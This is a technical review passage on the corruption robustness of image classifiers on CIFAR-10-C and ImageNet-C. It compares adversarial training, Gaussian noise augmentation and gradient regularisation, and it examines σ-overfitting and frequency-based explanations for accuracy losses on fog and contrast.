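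Later work has reused the other baselines without filling this gap. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) compares its own form of adversarial training, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, with eight methods on CIFAR-10-C, but gradient regularisation is not among them. The eight include ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial training, both versions of Gaussian augmentation and the perceptual variant, which had averaged 84.1% in the experiments of Kireev and colleagues. The new method beat that variant by 3.69 points, with a clean accuracy of 94.0%. Small-radius adversarial training can therefore do better on corruptions than the 83.4% in the table above, so any gradient penalty would have to achieve a larger gain to match it.

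## Why training on random noise differs from training on worst-case perturbations

Gaussian augmentation matched adversarial training on corruptions other than noise only when each batch included clean images. The two methods are still related, because simple geometry shows that a classifier that makes mistakes on images with random noise also makes mistakes on images very close to the clean one.

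### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

Ford and colleagues begin with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a flat plane. Its errors around a correctly classified picture fill the half-space on the far side of that plane. Let D be the distance from the clean picture to the plane. Gaussian noise moves the picture in all n directions at once, but only the component perpendicular to the plane brings it closer to the boundary, and that component is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The noisy picture is an error when the component exceeds D, so the error rate in noise is μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Solving for the distance gives

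$$D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original picture, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. In three dimensions, the same noise would typically have length 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. For a fixed σ and error rate, that distance stays the same as the number of dimensions increases, while the noise gets longer. On a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all of the surface lies close to any plane through the centre, so a plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface has to pass near the centre.

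For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise falls as the distance to the nearest error grows, so improving robustness to either random noise or worst-case perturbations improves both.

The formula also shows that a network can have a low error rate in noise and still make errors close to the original picture. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.1. When they tested it at the same noise level, about 40% of the test pictures had an error rate of at least 0.1%. If the decision boundary were flat, each of those pictures would have an error within a distance of 0.31.

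### How closely trained networks follow the formula

A neural network's decision boundary is not flat, so Ford and colleagues measured σ and D separately. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error, at distance D, within an ℓ2 distance of 1. If the boundary were flat, every image would fall on the line D = 2.33σ.

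Most images fell close to the line for CIFAR-10 networks with standard, noise and adversarial training, and for ImageNet networks with standard and noise training. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line, towards larger distances. PGD can miss an error that is closer than the one it finds, so the measured distances are upper bounds on the true distances.

Noise training and adversarial training each increased both the σ that a picture could tolerate and its distance from the boundary. Noise training had the larger effect on σ, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. In a linear classifier the two quantities would be proportional, so the training methods must bend the boundary in different ways, though most pictures stayed close to the line that a linear classifier would give. Both networks had also trained on much stronger perturbations than those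 that work best on corruptions: noise with σ up to 0.4, and attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

The formula can be much less accurate for individual images. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong class found an error at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance.

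Another result in the same paper holds for a decision boundary of any shape. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives the smallest boundary that a set of a given probability can have under a normal distribution. If a classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The distance equals this limit when the errors fill a half-space. Ford and colleagues estimated the distance by running PGD from a thousand noisy copies of each picture, and the five networks they tested were already close to the limit. Pushing errors further from noisy pictures therefore requires a lower error rate in noise.

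For a given error rate, the inequality sets a maximum distance to the nearest error but no minimum, so a network could make very few errors on noisy images and still have an error close to nearly every image. The inequality also concerns distances from noisy images, whereas adversarial training at a small radius uses points near clean ones.

The link does not hold for the handwritten digits of MNIST, where a network can resist small ℓ∞ attacks by rounding each pixel towards black or white. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. In pepper noise, which blackens random pixels, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%. Rounding is sharply non-linear, so there is no reason to expect the half-space formula to apply.

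### Noise lies on a sphere, attacks search a ball

Kireev and colleagues explain the difference between the methods by where their training images lie. The length of a Gaussian noise vector hardly varies. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.05, it averages 2.77, with a standard deviation of only about 0.035. When every training image is noisy, each one therefore lies in a thin shell around its clean original, and the network never trains on a clean image or on one with half as much noise. Training minimises the average loss over the shell, which "does not guarantee any behavior inside the sphere".

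Adversarial training minimises the largest loss in a ball centred on the clean image. The ball includes the clean image, so if the largest loss is low, the loss on the clean image is low too.

This argument concerns the objectives, and the contrast is weaker in the actual training procedure. The one-step ℓ2 attack that Kireev and colleagues used moves every picture by exactly ε, so its training pictures lie on the surface of the ball, just as noisy pictures lie on the surface of a larger one. Neither training set includes clean pictures. A one-step attack does not test the interior of the ball, which can lead to catastrophic overfitting at large radii. At a radius of 0.1, the loss probably changes steadily enough between the clean picture and the attacked one for training on the surface to protect the interior too.

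The size of the perturbation may therefore matter more than whether training minimises the average or the maximum loss. Kireev and colleagues consider this likely, since their best noise vectors were tens of times as long as their best adversarial radius. They also note that catastrophic overfitting resembles the failure of 100% noise, but leave open how the two are related. Training on noise of length 0.1 would help separate the effect of size from that of worst-case selection, but the weakest noise in their CIFAR-10 search, σ = 0.02, had a length of 1.1.

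### σ-overfitting

If training on a shell does not control the loss inside it, the loss should be lowest near the training noise level and higher at weaker noise. Kireev and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images. They added noise with σ between 0 and 0.1 and averaged the loss over images and noise draws. They compared four networks: one with standard training, one trained with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image, one trained with noise of σ = 0.1 on half the images, and one with adversarial training at radius 0.1.

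The 100% network's loss was lowest at a σ slightly below 0.05 and rose on both sides, so the network did worse on clean images than on moderately noisy ones. Kireev and colleagues call this σ-overfitting, because the network has adapted to the amount of noise as well as its type. The 50% network showed much less of it, and the adversarially trained network showed none.

Under the small-perturbation theory, the average loss of a ReLU classifier should rise with σ from the start, because the penalty for weak noise is never negative. In the 100% network, the loss is lower than at zero near σ = 0.05, the noise level used in training, so the formula gets the direction of the change wrong. The network's kinks must matter more at that distance than the local curvature does. A gradient penalty at the clean image is therefore a poor description of what 100% noise at σ = 0.05 does to this network.

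On ImageNet-100 the effect is stronger. Kireev and colleagues measured the loss for σ up to 1, the full range of a pixel, and found that the 100% network overfitted severely to its own noise level. The 50% network, which also trained on clean pictures, still had a local maximum in its loss near σ = 0.2, about 1.6 times its loss at σ = 0.45. The best 50% network trained at σ = 0.5, so half of its training pictures had no noise and the other half had a great deal. The maximum is where we would expect it from the shell argument. The loss also has the same pattern as in catastrophic overfitting, low at both kinds of training picture and higher between them.

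In *Training Image Derivatives*, Avrutskiy (2023) trained fully connected networks on a regression task, which was to work out the position of a cube's corners from a 41 × 41 picture, with noise of σ = 0.055 on every training picture. Larger networks fitted the noisy training pictures slightly better but did worse on clean pictures and at other noise levels. The error on clean test pictures rose from 1.93% with 1.5 million weights to 3.98% with 12 million.

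The error on clean versions of the training pictures also rose, from 1.61% to 2.31%, so overfitting to particular pictures cannot be the whole reason. A more flexible network seems better able to fit the shell without producing sensible outputs inside it. The networks and the task are far from image classification, so this is better evidence for the general mechanism than for the size of its effect in a ResNet.

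Avrutskiy also tried penalising the network's response to small changes in random directions, which is a form of gradient penalty on the outputs. This penalty gave similar results to noise training, but the highest worst-case robustness it achieved was slightly lower.

If adversarial training does not overfit to its perturbation size, adding clean pictures to the training data should not help. Kireev and colleagues tested four shares of attacked pictures in ℓ∞ training, from 25% to 100%. The 75% and 100% versions were about equally accurate on corruptions, and the other two were worse. They also tried AdvProp, which trains on both clean and attacked pictures but normalises the two groups separately inside the network. It beat plain ℓ∞ training by only 0.2 points on corruptions, but by 94.7% to 93.3% on clean pictures.

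### How much the explanation accounts for

The shell argument explains why training on 100% noise does badly and why adding clean pictures helps, but it is less good at predicting which corruptions benefit. If the only problem were high loss at distances below 2.77, adding clean pictures should help most with the corruptions closest to the clean picture. JPEG compression and pixelation are among the closest, with ℓ2 distances between about 1 and 3, yet the 50% network is only 1.2 points better than the 100% network on JPEG compression and 0.3 points better on pixelation. It is 7.9 points better on low contrast, where distances range from 2.8 to 9.5, and 10.2 points better on motion blur.

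How far a corruption moves a picture from the clean original may matter less than the kind of change it makes. Blur and low contrast reduce the variation from pixel to pixel. A network trained only on noisy pictures has never had to classify anything so smooth, even when the picture is close to the original. Mixing brings at least some smoother pictures into training.

The 50% network also trained on noise twice as strong as the 100% network did, so the difference between them can't be attributed to clean pictures alone. CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise runs from about σ = 0.04 to σ = 0.10, so the 100% network trained near the mild end of that range and the 50% network near the harsh end. Clean pictures may help partly by letting the network tolerate stronger noise during training.

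The argument does not imply that worst-case perturbations are better in general. Kireev and colleagues set out to explain why adversarial training beats Gaussian augmentation on corruptions, but it does not when Gaussian augmentation leaves half of each batch clean. The network trained with this half-clean augmentation leads by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10-C. That lead is unlikely to be due to chance if these methods vary as little as the perceptual variant of adversarial training, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points over three runs.

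The same reversal appears in calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10-C, the average mismatch was 13.2% with 100% noise, 10.5% with adversarial training and 9.1% with 50% noise. Adversarial training still has one practical advantage, since it achieves its results without training on any of the test corruptions.

Rusak and colleagues, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, come closer to isolating the effect of choosing the worst case. Their adversarial noise training uses a small generator network to turn Gaussian noise into the noise that most degrades the classifier's accuracy. The generator treats every pixel independently and produces noise of a fixed norm, so it can find the worst distribution of noise but cannot tailor a pattern to an individual image. Both this method and their ordinary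 noise training leave half of each batch clean, so the two differ mainly in whether the noise is adversarial.

The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The middle column gives the median length of Gaussian noise needed to make the network misclassify a picture.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise length needed | ImageNet-C accuracy without the noise group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
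| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 47.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0 | 136.7 | 47.7 |

Choosing the worst noise nearly doubled the amount of Gaussian noise the network could withstand, compared with ordinary noise training. It added 0.6 points on blur, weather and digital corruptions, where most of the gain came from training on strong noise, whether or not it was the worst.

Adversarial noise training can also overfit to the current perturbation. To stop the classifier from forgetting earlier noise patterns, Rusak and colleagues apply noise from earlier states of the generator to 20% of each batch. Without this step, accuracy on corruptions outside the noise group fell from 47.7% to 46.5%, which is lower than the result for training on ordinary noise.

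### Ways to reduce σ-overfitting

The simplest remedy is to mix clean and noisy pictures, but the bump on ImageNet-100 shows its limit. Another remedy is to draw σ at random for each picture, as Ford and colleagues do. The length of the noise is then spread evenly between zero and a maximum, so the training pictures fill the ball instead of lying on its surface. Clean pictures are still rare, though. With σ drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2, only one picture in twenty has a σ below 0.01.

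Drawing the noise level at random does not always help when the batch includes clean pictures. Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean and compared a fixed σ of 0.5 with a σ drawn from five values between 0.08 and 0.38. The two were almost equal over all of ImageNet-C, at 49.4% and 49.2%, but the fixed σ did better outside the noise group, at 47.1% against 45.2%. Part of that gap may be due to stronger noise, since 0.5 is higher than any of the five values. The result still counts against random σ as a general improvement, and it suggests that the exact noise level matters less for blur or fog than having strong noise alongside clean pictures.

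Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, combine random noise levels with a consistency loss. The network learns the correct label from the clean picture only, and an added term penalises any difference between its predictions for the clean and noisy versions:

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x+d)\big).$$

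KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and σ is drawn uniformly between 0 and σ_max. The CIFAR experiments used σ_max = 0.2 and a λ of 0.2 or 0.3. The noise columns below average the results for shot, impulse and speckle noise, excluding Gaussian noise because the networks trained on it.

| Training (ResNet-18) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, noise |
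|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3 | 60.3 | 75.8 | 30.6 |
| Fixed σ = 0.1 | 90.4 | 85.2 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| Random σ | 91.6 | 89.9 | 67.8 | 65.5 |
| Random σ with consistency loss | 93.6 | 90.9 | 72.8 | 68.4 |

Random σ improves on fixed σ in every column, with the largest gain on noise. The comparison is imperfect because the fixed-σ network also adds noise at test time and averages its predictions over ten noisy copies. With random σ alone, clean accuracy is still well below that of standard training. Adding the consistency loss recovers about three-quarters of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more than half on CIFAR-100.

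It is hard to say how much of this recovery comes from consistency itself. For a ReLU network and weak noise, the added term reduces to λ(σ_max²/6) tr H, which is λ times the penalty for random-σ noise. Ordinary training with a fraction λ of noisy images and the rest clean would have the same penalty, so at λ = 0.2 the small-noise theory makes the consistency loss equivalent to a batch with 20% noisy images. The experiments did not include such a mixed batch, so the benefit could come largely from training on clean labels.

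The method of Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also improved accuracy on corruptions other than noise. Judging by the averages they report for CIFAR-10, the gain was about 5.8 points for a DenseNet-121 and 4.6 points for a wider ResNet-18.

Noise can also vary within a picture. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) adds strong noise to one patch of a training picture and leaves the rest clean. This improved accuracy on both clean pictures and pictures with Gaussian noise. Its effect on other corruptions seems smaller. In the comparison by Rusak and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained this way scored 43.7% on ImageNet-C with the noise corruptions excluded, against 47.1% for one trained on batches in which half the pictures were clean and the rest had noise over the whole picture.

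### How a radius of 0.1 can help against changes fifty times larger

Protection against worst-case changes stops not far beyond the training radius, so the benefit on much larger corruptions needs another explanation.

For random noise, the half-space formula relates the error rate to the distance to the nearest error. Suppose a picture's nearest error is 0.05 away and the boundary is flat. The model then misclassifies 11% of copies with the mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C (σ about 0.04) and 31% of copies with the harshest (σ about 0.10). If training moves the nearest error to 0.1, these rates fall to 0.6% and 16%. The extra distance of 0.05, which would be invisible in the picture, removes nearly all the errors from the mildest noise, whose length is about 2.2, and half of those from the harshest, whose length is about 5.5.

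Ford and colleagues support this part of the account with measurements showing that trained networks roughly follow the formula. The account applies only to images that the network classifies correctly when clean, and large radii reduce the number of such images. This fits the results, in which accuracy on the noise group peaks at a radius of 0.2 and then declines.

The explanation is a conjecture for blur, weather and digital corruptions. Kireev and colleagues suggest that "a similar mechanism" may be at work and add that their setting is more complex because the corruptions are so varied. Ford and colleagues also say the relationship is more complicated for corruptions other than noise.

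In the half-space picture, a corruption of length 5 crosses a flat boundary 0.1 away if 2% of its length points towards that boundary. Moving the boundary to 0.2 raises the threshold to 4%. The extra distance therefore helps, as the conjecture requires, only if the corruption is almost perpendicular to the direction of the nearest error. Random noise meets this condition because it has no preferred direction. Blur and compression depend on the content of the picture, and nothing in the results above shows that they meet it.

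Results with the gradient penalty give some reason to doubt that distance explains all of the improvement from adversarial training. A flatter loss at the clean picture should also move errors further away, so if only distance mattered, gradient regularisation would achieve a similar share of adversarial training's improvement on every corruption. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, it came much closer to adversarial training on noise than on the other corruptions, though the choice of λ may have exaggerated the contrast. Even so, the pattern fits an explanation in which extra distance accounts for much of the improvement on noise, while adversarial training helps with blur and compression in some other way, such as by changing which features of the picture the network uses.

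## Frequency analysis: why accuracy on fog and low contrast falls

Adversarial training, Gaussian augmentation and gradient regularisation all improve a network's accuracy on noisy images but reduce it on foggy and low-contrast ones. One explanation is based on spatial frequency, which is how often brightness rises and falls across an image.

In a photograph of a brick house at dusk, the sky's gradual fade from light to dark is a low spatial frequency, and the repeated alternation of brick and mortar is a high one. The Fourier transform writes the picture as a sum of waves, each with a direction, a number of cycles and a strength. These strengths make up the picture's spectrum. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide, the frequencies run from zero (the average brightness) to 16 cycles across the picture, where neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark. Natural pictures have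 most of their strength at low frequencies.

### The spectrum of each corruption

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, subtracted clean CIFAR-10 images from their corrupted versions and averaged the spectra of the differences. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it has far more high-frequency content than a natural image. Many of the blurs also change mainly the high frequencies, whereas fog and low contrast change mostly the low ones.

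Describing the contrast corruption as low-frequency can be misleading. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the average brightness by the same fraction, so the difference between the original and corrupted images is a faded copy of the original. This difference has a low-frequency spectrum only because the original does, and fine detail loses contrast by the same factor as broad shapes. The benchmark's fog adds a smooth cloud pattern and then scales the result back into the pixel range, so it also fades the underlying image.

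### Fourier heat maps

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added a wave of a single frequency to test images and recorded the error rate. Repeating this for every frequency, with the wave's ℓ2 norm held fixed, gives a Fourier heat map. The CIFAR-10 maps used an ℓ2 norm of 4 and 1,000 test images.

The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks made far fewer errors at high frequencies, but they did slightly worse than the standard network at the very lowest. Noise training had the same effect on ImageNet.

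The weakness at low frequencies was clearer when Yin and colleagues added random noise of length 8, limited to a band of frequencies. When the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, the standard network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two. It did much worse than both on high-frequency noise.

Yin and colleagues conclude that both training methods bias a network towards low-frequency information. The network is then more accurate under corruptions that alter high frequencies and less accurate under those that alter low ones. The table gives their CIFAR-10-C accuracies in per cent. A filter removes high frequencies from the low-pass network's input, and AutoAugment trains on a learned mixture of image transformations.

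| Corruption | Standard | Gaussian | Adversarial | Low-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 | 75.0 | 81.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 85.6 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
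| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 88.4 | 82.6 | 86.9 | 89.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 96.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
| Elastic transform | 86.0 | 84.3 | 81.8 | 88.4 | 87.3 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 70.7 |
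| JPEG | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| **Average over corruptions** | **77.3** | **82.9** | **81.0** | **83.0** | **86.1** |
| **mCE** | **100** | **98** | **108** | **89** | **64** |

The mCE here divides each corruption's error by the standard network's error instead of AlexNet's. Adversarial training raises average accuracy by 3.7 points but worsens mCE, partly because the error on fog rises from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7. For Gaussian augmentation, the ratios are 2.8 on fog and 2.4 on contrast. Without those two corruptions, the mCE for Gaussian augmentation would be about 73.

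The adversarially trained network also loses 9.0 points on clean pictures, so its loss of 5.3 points on contrast isn't evidence of a special weakness there. But the standard network is an uncertain baseline for contrast, because a standard network in the earlier work of Ford and colleagues scored 85.7% on the harshest contrast setting, which is better than this network's average over all five settings.

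AutoAugment improves accuracy over standard training on all three of noise, fog and contrast, so a network does not have to give up one for another. Yin and colleagues had removed the brightness and contrast operations from its policy, though some of the remaining operations probably alter contrast too. They also trained networks on every corruption except one and tested them on the one left out. This raised accuracy on contrast from 82.3% to 90.2%, but on fog only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

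### Does a low-frequency bias cause the losses?

The low-pass network helps test whether relying on low frequencies causes the losses on fog and contrast, because its training involved neither noise nor attacks. Its accuracy was 8 points lower than the standard network's on fog and 13 points lower on contrast, but only 4 points lower on clean pictures. On ImageNet, a filter that removed a thin strip of the lowest frequencies raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast, but lowered it from 42.1% to 37.4% on impulse noise. Relying on low frequencies can therefore be enough to cause some loss of accuracy on fog and contrast.

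Removing high frequencies is not enough to produce the gains on noise. The low-pass filter keeps 15 × 15 of the 32 × 32 frequencies, so it removes nearly four-fifths of the energy of Gaussian noise. Yet it raised accuracy on shot noise by only 7 points, compared with 25 for noise training. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) reports that training a network to respond alike to a picture and its blurred copy lowered accuracy on noise by 1.9 points, while average accuracy over all corruptions rose by 0.3. Noise training probably also makes a network less sensitive to changes in the low frequencies.

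The result that is hardest to reconcile with the frequency account is one of Yin and colleagues' own. They trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same spectrum as the fog corruption, and the heat map shows that the network became more robust to low-frequency waves. If sensitivity to low frequencies were what makes fog harmful, accuracy on fog should have risen, but it fell at every severity.

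| Training | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Fog 4 | Fog 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

The average drops from 90.0% to 75.5%, not much better than the 71.9% for Gaussian augmentation. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images hold most of their content at low frequencies. That may explain why robustness to low-frequency noise is hard to achieve, but it doesn't explain why a network that has acquired some of it does worse on fog.

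Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, changed the frequency bias directly by adding a loss term that rewards a larger share of low frequencies in the Fourier transform of the input gradient. Reversing the term's sign rewards high frequencies instead. They used the term with standard training and with one-step adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

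| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 48.7 |
| Standard, towards low frequencies | 93.1 | 86.6 | 73.5 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial, towards high frequencies | 83.2 | 67.2 | 50.9 | 62.9 |
| Adversarial | 84.8 | 63.0 | 44.1 | 69.4 |
| Adversarial, towards low frequencies | 79.9 | 56.6 | 42.0 | 76.6 |

The adversarially trained networks follow the predicted order on all three corruptions. But the push towards high frequencies recovered only 4 of the 23 points lost to adversarial training on fog, and 7 of the 31 lost on contrast. These gains are only one to two times the standard deviation between runs. As a side effect, the push towards low frequencies prevented catastrophic overfitting and raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to 46%, so the last two rows differ in more than frequency bias. With standard training,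 the push towards low frequencies improved accuracy on noise by 5.6 points without reducing accuracy on fog.

More recent work also finds a small trade-off. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer without labels, using low-resolution images for the first three-quarters of training and full-resolution ones for the rest, then fitted a linear classifier to its outputs. Compared with training at full resolution throughout, this raised accuracy on a hundred-class version of ImageNet-C from 51.5% to 55.2% on contrast and from 47.1% to 48.2% on fog, but lowered it from 32.1% to 29.6% on Gaussian noise. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues infer that starting with low frequencies makes the network rely more on high ones, because they appear last in training.

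*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent support for the frequency account. It covers tasks unlike CIFAR-10, such as classifying tissue samples and textiles, where fine texture matters more than shape. Standard networks still relied on a few low frequencies, and mild fog cut their accuracy by as much as 70%. Removing the lowest frequencies from the training and test images improved accuracy on fog by up to 40%. However, the main experiments removed these frequencies after adding the fog, which also removed much of the fog itself. CIFAR-10 networks used a more balanced range of frequencies, and fog affected them much less.

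### The losses grow with the adversarial radius

Yin and colleagues compared networks at one training strength each. Kireev and colleagues varied the ℓ2 radius and found that accuracy on fog and contrast fell further with each increase.

| Corruption | Radius 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
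| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |

At a radius of 0.01, accuracy on low-contrast pictures has fallen by 4.1 points, while accuracy on brightened pictures has barely changed. A general decline in accuracy therefore can't explain the losses at small radii, though it probably contributes at radii of 0.5 and 1.

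The other two methods fit the same pattern. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rises from standard training to gradient regularisation, then to adversarial training at radius 0.1, then to Gaussian augmentation of every picture, while accuracy on both fog and contrast falls at each step. All three methods reduce sensitivity to small changes, which is a plausible common cause of the pattern.

Reduced sensitivity could also produce the low-frequency bias. Consider a linear classifier, and let aₖ be the strength of the useful signal at frequency k and wₖ the classifier's weight on it. The margin is Σₖwₖaₖ and the squared gradient norm is Σₖwₖ². The weights that reach a given margin m with the smallest gradient are

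$$w_k=\frac{m\,a_k}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

The gradient therefore takes on the spectrum of the signal, even though the penalty applies equally to all frequencies. If the signal is ten times as strong at a low frequency as at a high one, the low frequency gets ten times the weight and contributes a hundred times as much to the margin. Trained networks behave in a similar way. Chan and colleagues found that the spectra of input gradients were much closer to those of the training images in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of an adversarially trained network also resembled the training images in their spectra, whereas perturbations of a standard network were spread evenly across frequencies.

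Training partly on clean pictures weakens the pattern. Adding Gaussian noise to half the pictures gives higher accuracy on noise than adding it to all of them, and loses less accuracy on fog and contrast. AdvProp, which also keeps some pictures clean, scores 88.2% on fog, almost the same as standard training, but only 68.6% on contrast. The losses on fog and contrast may therefore have partly different causes.

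Zhang and colleagues avoided both losses by adding Gaussian noise to only one square patch of each picture. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 21.7% to 48.7%, and accuracy on fog and contrast rose by nearly 2 points each. The rest of the picture stays clean, so weak detail remains useful to the network. But they used a self-supervised transformer, which differs in many ways from the networks of Kireev and colleagues, so the architecture may also matter.

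### A weaker signal in a less sensitive network

Another possible explanation depends less on frequency. Fog and low contrast shrink the differences between parts of an image, so a network trained to respond weakly to small differences may miss them. The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect.

A two-class linear classifier shows how this could work. Suppose its margin on a picture is 3c − 1, where c is the share of the original contrast that remains and the constant −1 favours the wrong class. The classifier is right when c is above 33%. If training halves the signal term but not the constant, the margin becomes 1.5c − 1 and c must be above 67%. The five contrast severities in CIFAR-10-C keep about 75%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 15% of the contrast, so the original classifier fails at two of them and the less sensitive one at four. If training halved the constant too, the threshold would stay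 at 33%. The hypothesis therefore requires training to shrink the network's response to the picture more than its built-in bias towards particular classes.

Frequency alone does not explain why adversarial training at radius 0.1 lowers accuracy by 12.9 points on contrast but only 1.3 on brightness. By the measure of Chan and colleagues, the two corruptions are almost equally low in frequency, and the harshest brightness change moves a picture further in ℓ2 distance than the harshest contrast change. However, brightening a picture preserves most of the differences between its pixels, whereas lowering the contrast shrinks them all. Frost is another exception to the frequency account. Zhang and colleagues class it as a low-frequency corruption, yet adversarial training improves accuracy on it.

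The hypothesis would also explain the fog-noise result. Fog noise adds smooth patterns without fading the picture. A network that learns to ignore these patterns may become less responsive to smooth differences in general, including the faint ones that remain in real fog.

Other studies are consistent with the idea but did not test it on fog. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) found that adversarially trained networks have weaker first-layer responses, and describes these networks as insensitive to weak edges and textures. Lowering the contrast turns strong edges into weak ones. A perturbation of a given size also has more effect on a low-contrast picture. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) shows that a perturbation large enough to change the class a human sees in a low-contrast picture can leave it unchanged in a high-contrast one. In *On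 Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), networks trained on reduced-contrast pictures were 7 to 8 points less accurate under attacks of 2/255.

However, the training radius of 0.1 is too small on its own to hide a faded picture. The contrast distances measured by Kireev and colleagues imply that a typical CIFAR-10 picture lies about 11.2 from a uniform picture of the same average brightness. At 15% contrast that distance is still 1.7, or 17 times the radius. For the idea to hold, the network would have to be less responsive to changes much larger than those it trained on. The idea applies more easily to Gaussian augmentation, where the training noise has a length of 2.8 or 5.5, and more easily still to randomised smoothing, a method with provable robustness. Randomised smoothing also adds noise at test time, so the noise keeps its size while the picture fades.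 *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) reports drops of 35% to 75% for such networks on low-frequency corruptions such as fog and frost.

Low-contrast images still contain enough information to classify. *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks* (2019) fine-tuned networks on images of varied contrast, and the networks kept nearly all of their full-contrast accuracy down to 5% contrast. The drop in accuracy at low contrast therefore comes from how a network has learned to respond.

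Batch normalisation may be part of the problem. It rescales a network's internal features using averages and variances recorded during training. If a faded picture produces smaller features, the recorded values no longer match them. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recomputed these values from 32 corrupted pictures without retraining the network. On ImageNet-C, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 46.9% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and from 39.2% to 48.7% for a standard one, so the gap shrank from 8.1 points to 1.8.

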